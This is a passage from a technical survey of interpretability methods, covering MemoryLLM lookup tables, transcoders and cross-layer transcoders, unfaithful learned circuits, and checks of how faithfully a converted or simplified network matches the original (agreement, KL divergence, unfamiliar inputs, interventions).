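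The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so Jaiswal and colleagues can compute every possible output in advance. For their largest model, with 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, the full table of outputs takes up 12.6 gigabytes. The model can look up these outputs instead of computing them, so it takes 14.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 21.5 for a standard model.

Because the list is finite, researchers can check which tokens use similar keys. When Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by their activations in the first layer, they found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places. They call this surprising, but some clustering would probably appear even with random keys, because similar tokens often have similar starting vectors, and similar vectors match any set of keys in similar ways.

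A complete list is also long. The largest model has 5,464 hidden units in each of its 24 layers and uses SwiGLU, so one token can have over 130,000 nonzero activations. The lookup table stores only the sum for each layer, so it doesn't show the individual units, but anyone with the weights can recompute them.

The restriction reduces performance. The table compares the perplexity of models trained on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. "Active" parameters exclude those that the lookup table replaces.

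| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | C4 (web text) | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 737M | 737M | 19.73 | 25.49 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 20.93 | 27.26 |
| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 22.08 | 29.98 |
| Standard | 265M | 265M | 23.19 | 32.22 |

At the same total size, MemoryLLM's perplexity is 12 percent higher than a standard model's on web text and 18 percent higher on Wikipedia. Even the larger MemoryLLM does worse than a standard model with 737 million parameters. MemoryLLM compares well only when models are matched by active parameters, which matter for the memory needed to run a model but not for its total storage.

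A second version, Flex-MemoryLLM, comes close to the standard model by moving up to three eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a part that takes the residual stream as input. The lookup table can't cover that part.

Jaiswal and colleagues also scaled down the output of the feed-forward layers to find out which tasks depend on them. Halving it lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 36 to 11 percent, while accuracy on several tasks that they class as reasoning changed little. They conclude that these layers matter more for recall than for reasoning. However, one of the reasoning tasks, Winogrande, has two possible answers per question, and the model started at 52 percent, so its accuracy was already close to chance.

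Jaiswal and colleagues trained MemoryLLM from scratch rather than converting an existing model, so its lists can't explain what a standard model has stored. The lists also leave out how context affects a decision, because a word such as "bank" retrieves the same vectors whether the text is about rivers or money, and attention has to account for the context.

*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) gives a language model a different kind of memory, with 262,144 slots whose contents change as the model processes text.

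## Training a sparse substitute for a feed-forward layer

A feed-forward layer's keys and values describe it exactly, but hundreds of them can be active for a single token. A transcoder is a separate, wider layer that learns to produce the same outputs with far fewer active units. The language model's weights are frozen while the transcoder trains, so any difference between the transcoder's output and the original layer's is the transcoder's error.

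### Learning to imitate a layer

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the idea its first detailed test. Their transcoder has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the original layer, and z lists the activations of the transcoder's hidden units, which researchers call features. Each row of W_enc is one feature's key, and the matching column of W_dec is its value. A transcoder is therefore a key-value memory of the same form as the layer it approximates.

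For each input, training minimizes

‖FF(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the squared error in the output. The second is a penalty on activations, and λ sets how much it counts.

The three-unit layer in the previous section turned the input (1,2) into (2,2). A transcoder with four features could imitate it like this, with b_dec set to zero:

| Feature | Key | Bias | Activation | Value | Contribution |
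|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) | −1 | 1 | (1.5,1.5) | (1.5,1.5) |
| 2 | (−1,1) | 0 | 1 | (0.3,0.7) | (0.3,0.7) |
| 3 | (1,−1) | 0 | 0 | (0,3) | (0,0) |
| 4 | (1,0) | −2 | 0 | (3.5,0) | (0,0) |

The two active features add up to (1.8,2.2), which leaves an error of (0.2,−0.2). The squared error is 0.08, or 1 percent of the output's squared length. Switching off feature 2 would raise the squared error to 0.5 and lower the penalty by λ, so keeping the feature gives a lower sum of error and penalty on this input as long as λ is below 0.42. For the input (3,1), features 3 and 4 are active, and the transcoder outputs (3.5,6) while the original layer outputs (4,6).

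Halving a feature's key and bias and doubling its value halves the activation, which lowers this penalty without changing the output, so training also has to control the length of the values. Many later transcoders drop the penalty and instead keep only the k largest activations.

A feature can affect a later one through the value it adds to the residual stream. Leaving aside attention and normalization, it contributes its activation times the dot product of its value and the later feature's key to the later feature's input, before the activation function. The dot product is the same for every input, so it works like a weighted link between the two features, though nearly every pair has one. The original units have such links too, but the transcoder has the advantage that fewer of them matter for a given token.

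Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much a person can learn from these links. They took a feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and tried to work out what it responds to without looking at any text that activates it. They compared keys with the starting vectors of tokens and found earlier features for surnames, years and semicolons that fed into it. They guessed that it detects semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the texts that activated it most confirmed this.

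### Loss and readability in the main experiments

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for GPT-2 small and for two models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and compared the transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the layers' outputs. With similar numbers of active features, the transcoders raised the prediction loss no more than the autoencoders did. However, the researchers chose the learning rate by testing only transcoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage.

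They also judged 50 features from the transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder trained on the layer's inputs, without knowing which method had produced each one. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 16 of those autoencoder features seemed to respond to one token whatever the context, compared with six of the transcoder features. That leaves 35 transcoder features and 22 autoencoder features whose patterns go beyond a single token.

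Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made a larger comparison and added a skip transcoder, which has an extra term, W_skip x, that sends the input directly to the output through a single weight matrix. The detection score in the table below works like the description score of Ye and colleagues, except that half of the 100 texts activate the feature, so guessing scores 50%. The last three columns show the percentage increase in prediction loss when the substitute's output replaces the original layer's output.

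| Model | Features | k | Detection: autoencoder | Detection: transcoder | Detection: skip | Loss: autoencoder | Loss: transcoder | Loss: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 32 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 64 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 32 | 72.7 | – | 83.8 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 71.7 | – | 79.4 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
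| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 75.8 | – | 79.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Skip transcoders beat autoencoders in every comparison, but plain transcoders beat them only on readability. Both times the table includes a plain transcoder, it raises the loss more than the autoencoder does. Its loss also gets worse when k, the number of active features, doubles from 32 to 64. A transcoder with 64 active features can do everything that one with 32 can, so something probably went wrong in training.

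The skip term's contribution is hard to interpret because the term is a dense weight matrix and the interpretability scores cover only the features. Paulo and colleagues leave its role to later work. If the skip term produces much of the layer's output, a list of active features would omit that part of the explanation.

### Replacing all the layers at once

Replacing a single layer is an easy test because the rest of the network is unchanged. When transcoders replace every feed-forward layer, their errors accumulate, as codebook errors did in a frozen model.

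Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this at the AI company Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature has one key, which reads the residual stream at its own layer, and a separate value for that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec^(m→ℓ) z_m, summed over layers m from 1 to ℓ.

A model often has similar features in several consecutive layers, and one cross-layer feature can replace them all. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer. However, a cross-layer transcoder has to store more. The smaller of the two models that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 17 feed-forward layers, so its cross-layer transcoder needs 153 tables of values, compared with 17 for per-layer transcoders.

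A replacement model is the original network with all its feed-forward outputs replaced by these reconstructions. With 10 million features, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so it was harder than a test on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. Even so, the replacement model changed half of these answers, so it can't explain the original's decisions on its own.

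To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones. They also record the numbers that normalization divides by.
2. At each layer and token, they subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the original output. The difference is an error term.
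3. They run the replacement with the recorded attention patterns and divisors, and add the error terms back in.

All the activations and outputs now match the original exactly. In the small example, adding (0.2,−0.2) to the transcoder's output for (1,2) gives the correct (2,2). The correction works only for that input. Adding it to the output for (3,1) gives (3.7,5.8), which still differs from the correct (4,6).

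Any transcoder would achieve this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. Even if every feature were inactive, the error terms would contain the whole output. A better measure is what Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score, the fraction of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt through features rather than to error terms. For one example prompt it was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders, so even the better explanation leaves 39 percent of the influence unexplained. In a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, and they couldn't trace why the model refused.

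Frozen attention leaves another gap. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The local replacement model traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it can't show the interesting part, which is why attention selected that word.

### Choosing the width and the sparsity

More features allow a closer fit, but some of them may never be used. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured this in small language models whose own feed-forward layers keep only the k largest activations. With 8,192 units and k = 8, 3.5 percent of the units were dead, meaning active less than once in a million tokens. Doubling the width raised this to 22.9 percent, and raising k to 16 at the larger width lowered it to 15.7 percent. These figures are for units in a model, but the same rule selects features in a transcoder.

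A wide transcoder may also split one feature into several narrower ones. Ye and colleagues tested for a related fault, absorption, in which specific features sometimes activate in place of a general one. Readers of the general feature's description would then expect it to be active where it isn't. Paulo and colleagues found absorption about as often in transcoders as in autoencoders, though their measurements were noisy.

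Retraining a transcoder from a different random start helps show whether its extra features are worth having. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) retrained transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that had a close match in the second run. About 9,800 of 32,000 features recurred, but only 22,000 of a million did, and those 22,000 accounted for just 14 percent of feature activations. Most of the features the wider transcoder added were therefore specific to one training run.

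The sparsity setting trades unexplained error against the length of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty for each feature of the form

λ tanh(c · ‖value‖ · activation),

where c is a constant and ‖value‖ is the length of all the feature's values joined into one vector. Including the length closes the loophole in the simpler penalty. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features. Their transcoders still have on the order of a hundred active features per token.

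### The same output by a different route

Training rewards a transcoder for matching the original layer's outputs with few active features, but not for computing them in the same way. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he describes as very preliminary, Olah (2025) shows how a transcoder can match the outputs but compute them differently. The original layer in his example replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, treating each number separately. When trained on varied inputs, a transcoder learned to do the same.

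Olah then made one input, with ones in its first three places and zeros elsewhere, appear repeatedly in the training data. When this input made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned a feature specific to it. Handling the input the original way takes three active features, while memorizing it takes one, so the sparsity penalty favours memorizing.

The memorizing feature and the original layer respond differently to a small change in the input. Suppose the feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes any positive result to all three places. For (1,1,1) it correctly gives (1,1,1). For (1.1,1,1) the original layer gives (1.1,1,1), but the feature gives (1.1,1.1,1.1). Their Jacobians, tables of how strongly each output responds to each input, therefore differ. When Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians, the memorizing feature disappeared.

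Olah points out that a single-layer transcoder can differ only so much from the original model's computation, because it has to reproduce the model's state after every step. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom. For example, a model's first layer might check whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer might check whether both are true. If the four inputs are yes-or-no values, the final answer is yes for four combinations of them. A cross-layer transcoder can give each of these combinations its own first-layer feature and let those features write the second layer's output directly. It then gets every answer right without any second-layer features, so the explanation leaves out the second step.

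*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of shortcut in a small Boolean model and attributes it to commonly used sparsity penalties. In the formula above, two features with values of length 1 have a combined length of 2, but one feature with both values has a length of √2 (about 1.4), so the penalty favours the single feature. The paper also finds cases in real language models where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders give very different explanations of the same behaviour. Nobody knows the true mechanism in these cases, so they don't show which explanation is wrong.

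Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible example. On the capital-cities prompt, separate transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder leaves out this interaction.

The true keys and values in Korznikov and colleagues' small models are known, and only eight are active at a time, so what a transcoder learns can be checked directly. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder with the correct width and the correct k on one layer. It reproduced the output with an error of 1 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for an autoencoder. Even under these ideal conditions, the values it learned were often far from the true ones. The average cosine similarity between a true value and the closest learned one was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. The autoencoder scored 0.465,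 and random directions would score about 0.24.

### Features that copy the original units

Feature 3 in the small example has the same key and value as the second unit of the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski call such copies neuron features. They count a feature as a neuron feature if its key and value both have a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same original unit. In 13 published transcoders, neuron features typically account for around half or more of all feature activations in late layers and very few in early ones.

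In the layer of Gemma 3 4B that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied most closely, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original layer's, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone reached the same figure, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. At most widths, more than half of the features that recurred between training runs were also neuron features. In one type of transcoder, many of the remaining features had barely moved from their random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the neuron features correspond reliably to something in the original layer.

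Part of this result follows from the definition, since a feature that copies a unit's key and value will tend to copy its part of the Jacobian. Olah also argues that a good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly. If a layer is in superposition, changing one feature slightly disturbs others that share its units, and a readable copy should leave out that interference. Leaving it out could explain why the overall match is only 0.3, but less clearly explains why the other features contribute almost nothing.

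If the useful features are mostly copies of the original units, the units themselves might work just as well. Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only the most active original units does worse than transcoders on all their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result until they trained a linear correction on the output of the remaining units. With the correction, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with a transcoder, although the layer's output was still less accurate. The comparison isn't quite even, because they trained the correction partly to match the original model's predictions, while transcoders are normally trained only to match the layer's output.

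Transcoders detect some things that single units miss, such as two-word phrases. For 1,500 of these phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6 percent of the time, while the best original unit almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases separately or the transcoder creates the distinction.

They also suggest starting each feature from an original unit's key instead of a random one. At a width of 256,000 features, this raised the share of features with a key similar to a unit's from 11 to 92 percent, and training reached the same loss sooner. The similarity then comes largely from the starting point, so it is no longer independent evidence that training discovered the mechanism.

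### Testing the features in the original model

Even if the replacement's weights differ from the original model's, its predictions can be tested by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether the effect matches. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original and in the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over subsequent layers and were larger in the size of the effects than in their direction. The error terms can't prevent this because they correct the local replacement model only on the unchanged prompt.

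*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports more encouraging results with transcoders that learn only how fine-tuning changed a model's feed-forward layers. About 5,600 features, or 2.4 percent of the total, were linked to hesitation words such as "wait". Removing them from the adapter shortened responses by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses but slightly reduced accuracy. These results support the view that the features contribute to hesitation, but they don't confirm every link drawn between the features.

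The strength of such an effect can depend heavily on the transcoder. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to redirect open language models in a poetry task by changing cross-layer features. The intended word reached a probability of 0.48 to 0.85 with one family of transcoders but never exceeded 0.000005 with another. The results varied with the transcoder rather than the model, so a failed intervention may show only that the transcoder lacks a suitable feature.

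## Checking what the converted network still gets right

How strictly a converted network should be checked depends on its purpose. If it will replace the original, it only has to perform well, and it can be right where the original was wrong. If it is meant to explain the original, it has to give the same answers, including the mistakes. If the original mistakes a dog for a cat but the converted network correctly answers "dog", the converted network's active units explain an answer that the original didn't give.

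An explanation based on a replacement model is first of all an explanation of the replacement, and it holds for the original only if the replacement is faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about transcoders and compares the replacement to a model organism, which biologists study in place of the organism they want to understand.

A reviewer should start with task accuracy, which takes the least work to check, and then check whether the original and converted networks give the same answer for each input and how closely their output probabilities match. The next steps are to test both networks on unfamiliar inputs and then to make the same change in both and compare the effects. Good accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs may be enough if the converted network will only replace the original, but all five checks are needed if it will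 be used to explain the original's decisions.

### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a network's top answer is correct:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ].

Here n is the number of test inputs, f(xᵢ) is the network's top answer for input i, and yᵢ is the correct label. The bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Agreement compares the original network f with the converted network g instead:

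agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)].

Two networks with nearly equal accuracy can still disagree often. For example, the two ResNet-18 networks of Gripon and colleagues had accuracies of 95.21 and 95.25 percent, so they were wrong on 4.79 and 4.75 percent of the images. They can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 9.54 percent of the images, which happens if they never get the same image wrong.

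For the lower bound, the more accurate network must be right on at least 0.04 percent of the images that the other gets wrong, and the two disagree on all of those. They disagree nowhere else if the more accurate network's mistakes are all shared by the other, with the same wrong answers. For any two accuracies a and b,

|a − b| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(1, (1 − a) + (1 − b)).

Given their accuracies, the two networks could disagree on as few as 4 of the 10,000 test images or as many as 954. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on a little over 900. Networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, so the true number is probably lower, but we can't calculate how much lower from the accuracies alone.

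High agreement can also be misleading, because accurate networks agree with each other even if neither is a copy of the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 percent. These accuracies alone imply that the best model agrees with the weakest on at most 60 percent of inputs and with the middle one on at least 70 percent. The middle model agrees with the best one more often because it is more accurate, even though it wasn't trained to copy it.

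Knowledge distillation trains a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher, so, as with conversion, the new network may not match the original. Stanton and colleagues gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, which made a perfect copy possible. With a small network and enough images of handwritten characters, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99 percent of test digits. With a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, agreement was far lower. Adding artificial training images made the student agree with its teacher more often but lowered its accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than the teacher without them. The researchers identify optimization as a key reason for the poor match, since training failed to find suitable weights even though they existed.

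Later work on distillation also found that agreement and accuracy differ. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students never agreed completely with an identical teacher, although those that agreed more also gained more from distillation on small datasets. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance in language models. It measured agreement by comparing the wording and meaning of whole responses, so its results aren't directly comparable with those for image classifiers.

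The level of agreement needed depends on the purpose. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports agreement of 93.5, 80.3 and 82.8 percent between a graph classifier and the surrogate used to explain it, and calls this consistently high. For an explanation, 80.3 percent seems low to me, because the surrogate would disagree with the classifier in about one case in five.

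### Agreement of the output probabilities

Two networks can share a top answer and differ in everything else they predict. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the test inputs:

average KL = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that the original gives to answer j for input i, and qᵢⱼ is the converted network's. It is zero only if all the probabilities match.

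Suppose the original network gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the converted network gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer is the same, but the divergence is 0.23. If the original instead gives 0.51 and 0.49 and the converted network gives 0.49 and 0.51, the top answers differ, but the divergence is only 0.0008. A reviewer therefore needs to check both whether the top answers match and how large the divergence is.

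The divergence matters most for networks that generate text. In Tamkin and colleagues' state machine, codebooks lowered next-digit accuracy by one point but eliminated a third of the valid transitions. If a converted network moves 10 percent of the probability to digits that had zero probability in the original, the divergence is at least −log 0.9, or about 0.11, even if the most likely digit stays the same.

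*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports both measures for transcoder replacement models of four sizes, using 50 prompts per size and task stage. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the top token matched 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in the deliberately difficult test by Ameisen and colleagues. Agreement figures are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test inputs. The number of inputs matters too, because even 50 matches out of 50 could occur with a true disagreement rate of nearly 6 percent.

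The paper concludes that a poor transcoder can't explain why it found no circuit of a certain type in this model. Agreement on outputs doesn't establish this conclusion, because a transcoder can produce the same token as the model through a different computation that leaves out the circuit.

Researchers also measure how well a substitute reproduces the layer it replaces. The fraction of variance unexplained is

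FVU = Σ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²,

where yᵢ is the original layer's output, ŷᵢ is the substitute's, and ȳ is the average output. A value above 1 is worse than always giving the average. Shabalin and Piotrowski got such a value when they kept only a layer's most active units. Adding more terms to their linear correction lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. A more exact copy of a layer's output doesn't necessarily give better predictions, so a low FVU can't replace a test of the whole network.

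### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

All these measures depend on the test data, which usually resemble the data used for the conversion. A reviewer should repeat them on inputs that differ in a systematic way and report the gap:

gap = agreement on familiar inputs − agreement on unfamiliar inputs.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on strings of balanced brackets and on code completion, then tested whether simplified versions matched the originals on data that differed systematically from the training data. They simplified the models' hidden states by dimensionality reduction, which keeps only the few directions in which the states vary most, and by clustering, which replaces each state with the centre of a group of similar states. The simplified models could match the originals closely on data similar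 to the training data, but the match was consistently worse on the systematically different data.

Bracket matching shows how this can happen. After "([{", a model has to keep track of all three open brackets to close them in the right order. Suppose that familiar strings never have more than four open brackets and that clustering finds one centre for each depth. A string with five open brackets puts the original into a new state, which the simplified model replaces with the nearest centre, probably the one for depth four. The original may still close all five correctly, but the simplified model no longer has the right count. Codebooks carry the same risk because they build every new state from codes learned on old ones.

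Pruning, which switches off most of a network, can go wrong in a similar way. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a model that completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", where the correct pronoun refers to the first person. The post searches for small sets of units, or circuits, that can still do the task with all other units switched off, using only sentences with one male and one female name. On these sentences, a circuit can get the pronoun right by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender.

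Sentences with two names of the same gender distinguish the rules. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these sentences, so it can't have relied on the second name alone. Of 100 pruning runs from different random starts, 77 produced circuits that performed well enough on the familiar sentences to keep. Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender. An explanation based on one of them would get the original model's rule wrong, and no test on the familiar sentences would reveal the error.

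### Response to the same intervention

A converted network may compute its outputs differently from the original even if the two agree on every input. To check for this, a reviewer can make the same change in both networks and compare the effects.

The simplest change is to the input, which requires no access to the inner units. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked language models yes-or-no questions about a passage, then removed one sentence at a time. They measured each model's answer by its log-odds, ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no), and the effect of a sentence by the change in log-odds, Δℓ, when they removed it. Their two scores are squared correlations between models:

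prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_f, ℓ_g)

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_f, Δℓ_g).

Across pairs of eleven models, median agreement was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for the effects of removing a sentence. Models that give the same answer can therefore depend on different parts of the passage. Part of the agreement on predictions came from the models choosing the same yes or no answer. Between one Llama model and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all questions but fell to 0.42 and 0.35 when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their correct answer.

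These models were trained separately, so a good conversion should score higher. The same two scores would work for conversions, but they can't replace the KL divergence. If a converted network halves all of the original's log-odds, both scores are a perfect 1 even though the probabilities differ.

Similar internal signals don't guarantee similar effects either. Attention patterns, averaged over heads and layers, were similar between the open models (median r² of 0.904), but attention in one model predicted almost nothing about the effect of removing sentences in another (median r² of 0.005).

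A stricter test, the interchange intervention, runs a network on one input but gives some of its inner units the activations they had on another input. The model from the previous section answers yes if a differs from b and c differs from d, so it answers yes to (yes, no, yes, no). If we copy in the result of its "c differs from d" step from a run on (yes, no, yes, yes), the answer should become no. The cross-layer transcoder that memorizes four input combinations agrees with the model on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its features represents "c differs from d", so it has no activation for that step to copy.

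*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores such tests by the proportion of examples on which both networks give the same output. This average can hide a group of inputs on which the explanation always fails, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for sets of inputs on which it holds completely.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the score as

F = 1 − E[d(f(x; ω(i)), g(x; i))].

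Here i is a change to the converted network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the original, and d measures how far apart the outputs are, from 0 to 1. E is the average over randomly chosen inputs and changes, so F depends on how the reviewer chooses the changes.

Asiaee tested this on a digit classifier with 512 units in its second hidden layer. He reduced the layer to 64 or 256 units by keeping those that varied most, by approximating removed units from the remaining ones, or by choosing units at random. Then, with a given probability, he replaced each remaining unit's activation with its activation for a different image. The table shows how often the original and reduced networks still gave the same answer.

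| Reduction | Units kept | 10% chance of replacement | 50% chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most variable units | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Approximation | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Random units | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |
| Most variable units | 64 | 0.633 | 0.364 |
| Approximation | 64 | 0.929 | 0.462 |

With mild changes, even a random half of the units scores 0.954, so a score of 0.95 is weak evidence that a conversion worked well. The ranking of the methods also depends on how many units remain. Replacing half the activations mixes two images into a state that may never occur in normal use, so the low scores in the last column may not matter for ordinary decisions. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both mild and strong changes.

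Asiaee also works out how many tests are needed. With 95 percent confidence, the average of n independent tests scored from 0 to 1 lies within √(log 40/(2n)) of the true value. A thousand tests give a margin of about 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of one point takes more than 18,000. The same bound applies to agreement, but only if the reviewer fixes n in advance instead of stopping when the result looks good. His alternative method remains valid if the reviewer checks the results repeatedly, and it adapts to how much they vary. For the best reduction in the table, it needed 64 tests to establish a score of at least 0.90 under mild changes, compared with 1,141 for a more conservative method.

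For very small changes, a reviewer can compare the two networks' Jacobians. Olah points out that the full tables aren't necessary, because the squared difference between two Jacobians can be estimated from

E‖J_f v − J_g v‖²,

the average squared difference in the two responses to a random direction v.

### What to compare the results with

Many conversions include extra training, which can change a network's accuracy by itself. Suppose an original network scores 95.0 percent and its converted version scores 95.1. If the original reaches 95.6 with the same extra training and no conversion, the conversion lowered accuracy by half a point. The extra training will also change some of the original's answers, so comparing the original before and after that training gives a baseline for how often the converted network agrees with the original.

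Another baseline is a smaller ordinary network trained on the same data, like the one that matched Tamkin and colleagues' main codebook model. Someone choosing a network could take the smaller one unless the codes justify using a larger one. *Faithful to What?* (2025) makes a similar comparison between linear surrogates, which copy a neural network with a weighted sum of the inputs, and an ordinary linear regression trained directly on the data. A surrogate's fidelity measures how well it matches the network, which doesn't guarantee good predictions on the task, so the regression serves as the baseline for those predictions.

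With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 95 percent, the choice of images alone produces a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, five times the 0.04-point difference between the two ResNet-18 results. Training from different random starts adds further variation, so the comparison needs several starts. These runs also show how often networks agree when neither was converted from the other. If two ordinary networks from different starts agree on 96 percent of images, a converted network that agrees with its original on 96 percent may have kept nothing specific to that original.

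Stanton and colleagues use a stricter version of this comparison. They train one student from the teacher and another, by the same procedure, from an independently trained teacher, then measure how often each student agrees with the first teacher. The equivalent test for a conversion is to convert a second, independently trained network in the same way and measure how often each converted network agrees with the first original. If both agree with it equally often, the agreement comes from their general accuracy.

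Testing the conversion procedure on a task the original network never learned can show whether the procedure itself creates the behaviour. In the post on pruning, the test task was to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", which makes no sense in those sentences. Pruning found circuits of about 30 units that were right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 units for the real pronoun task. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but finding a small circuit that does a task well is not enough to show that the original network does the task that way.

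## Explaining a single decision from the units that won

A person can explain a single decision of a sparse network in four steps:

1. List the units that are active for the input.
2. Name each unit by looking at the inputs that activate it.
3. Calculate how much each unit contributes to the output.
4. Switch off the units that seem to matter and check whether the decision changes.

This method explains a decision with the network's own units, so a researcher can test the explanation by removing one of them and running the network again. Papernot and McDaniel explained decisions with similar training examples, which don't show what produced the answer.

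Suppose a network has to choose between "dog" and "wolf", and four units in its last hidden layer are active. Each unit adds its activation times a weight to the score of each class.

| Unit's name | Activation | Weight for dog | Weight for wolf | Contribution to dog's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluffy and white | 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| Egret | 7 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.7 |
| Large white dog | 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | +1.6 |
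| Black coat | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.7 |

Dog beats wolf by 0.7. The most active unit supports both classes, so dog still wins by 0.2 without it. Switching off the "large white dog" unit, which is less than half as active, makes wolf win by 0.9. Ranking the units by activation would therefore have put a less important unit first.

The contributions also show how many units an explanation must name to account for most of a decision. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) counts how many named concepts it takes to cover a chosen share of the total absolute contribution to a class. By the same count, the absolute contributions to dog's lead add up to 3.5, and it takes three of the four units to cover 80 percent of that total.

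This arithmetic is exact only for units that feed directly into the class scores. Later layers transform the output of earlier units, so a researcher has to estimate the earlier units' contributions, for example by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the score. The researcher can then check an estimate by switching off the unit.

A researcher can switch off the winning unit in a winner-takes-all block in two ways. Setting its output to zero leaves the block without a winner, which never happens in normal use. Removing it from the competition lets the runner-up win, and the runner-up may push the decision the same way. If the network picks its winners at random, the researcher also has to reuse the same random draws, because otherwise a different winner elsewhere could change the decision.

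### How competition shortens the list

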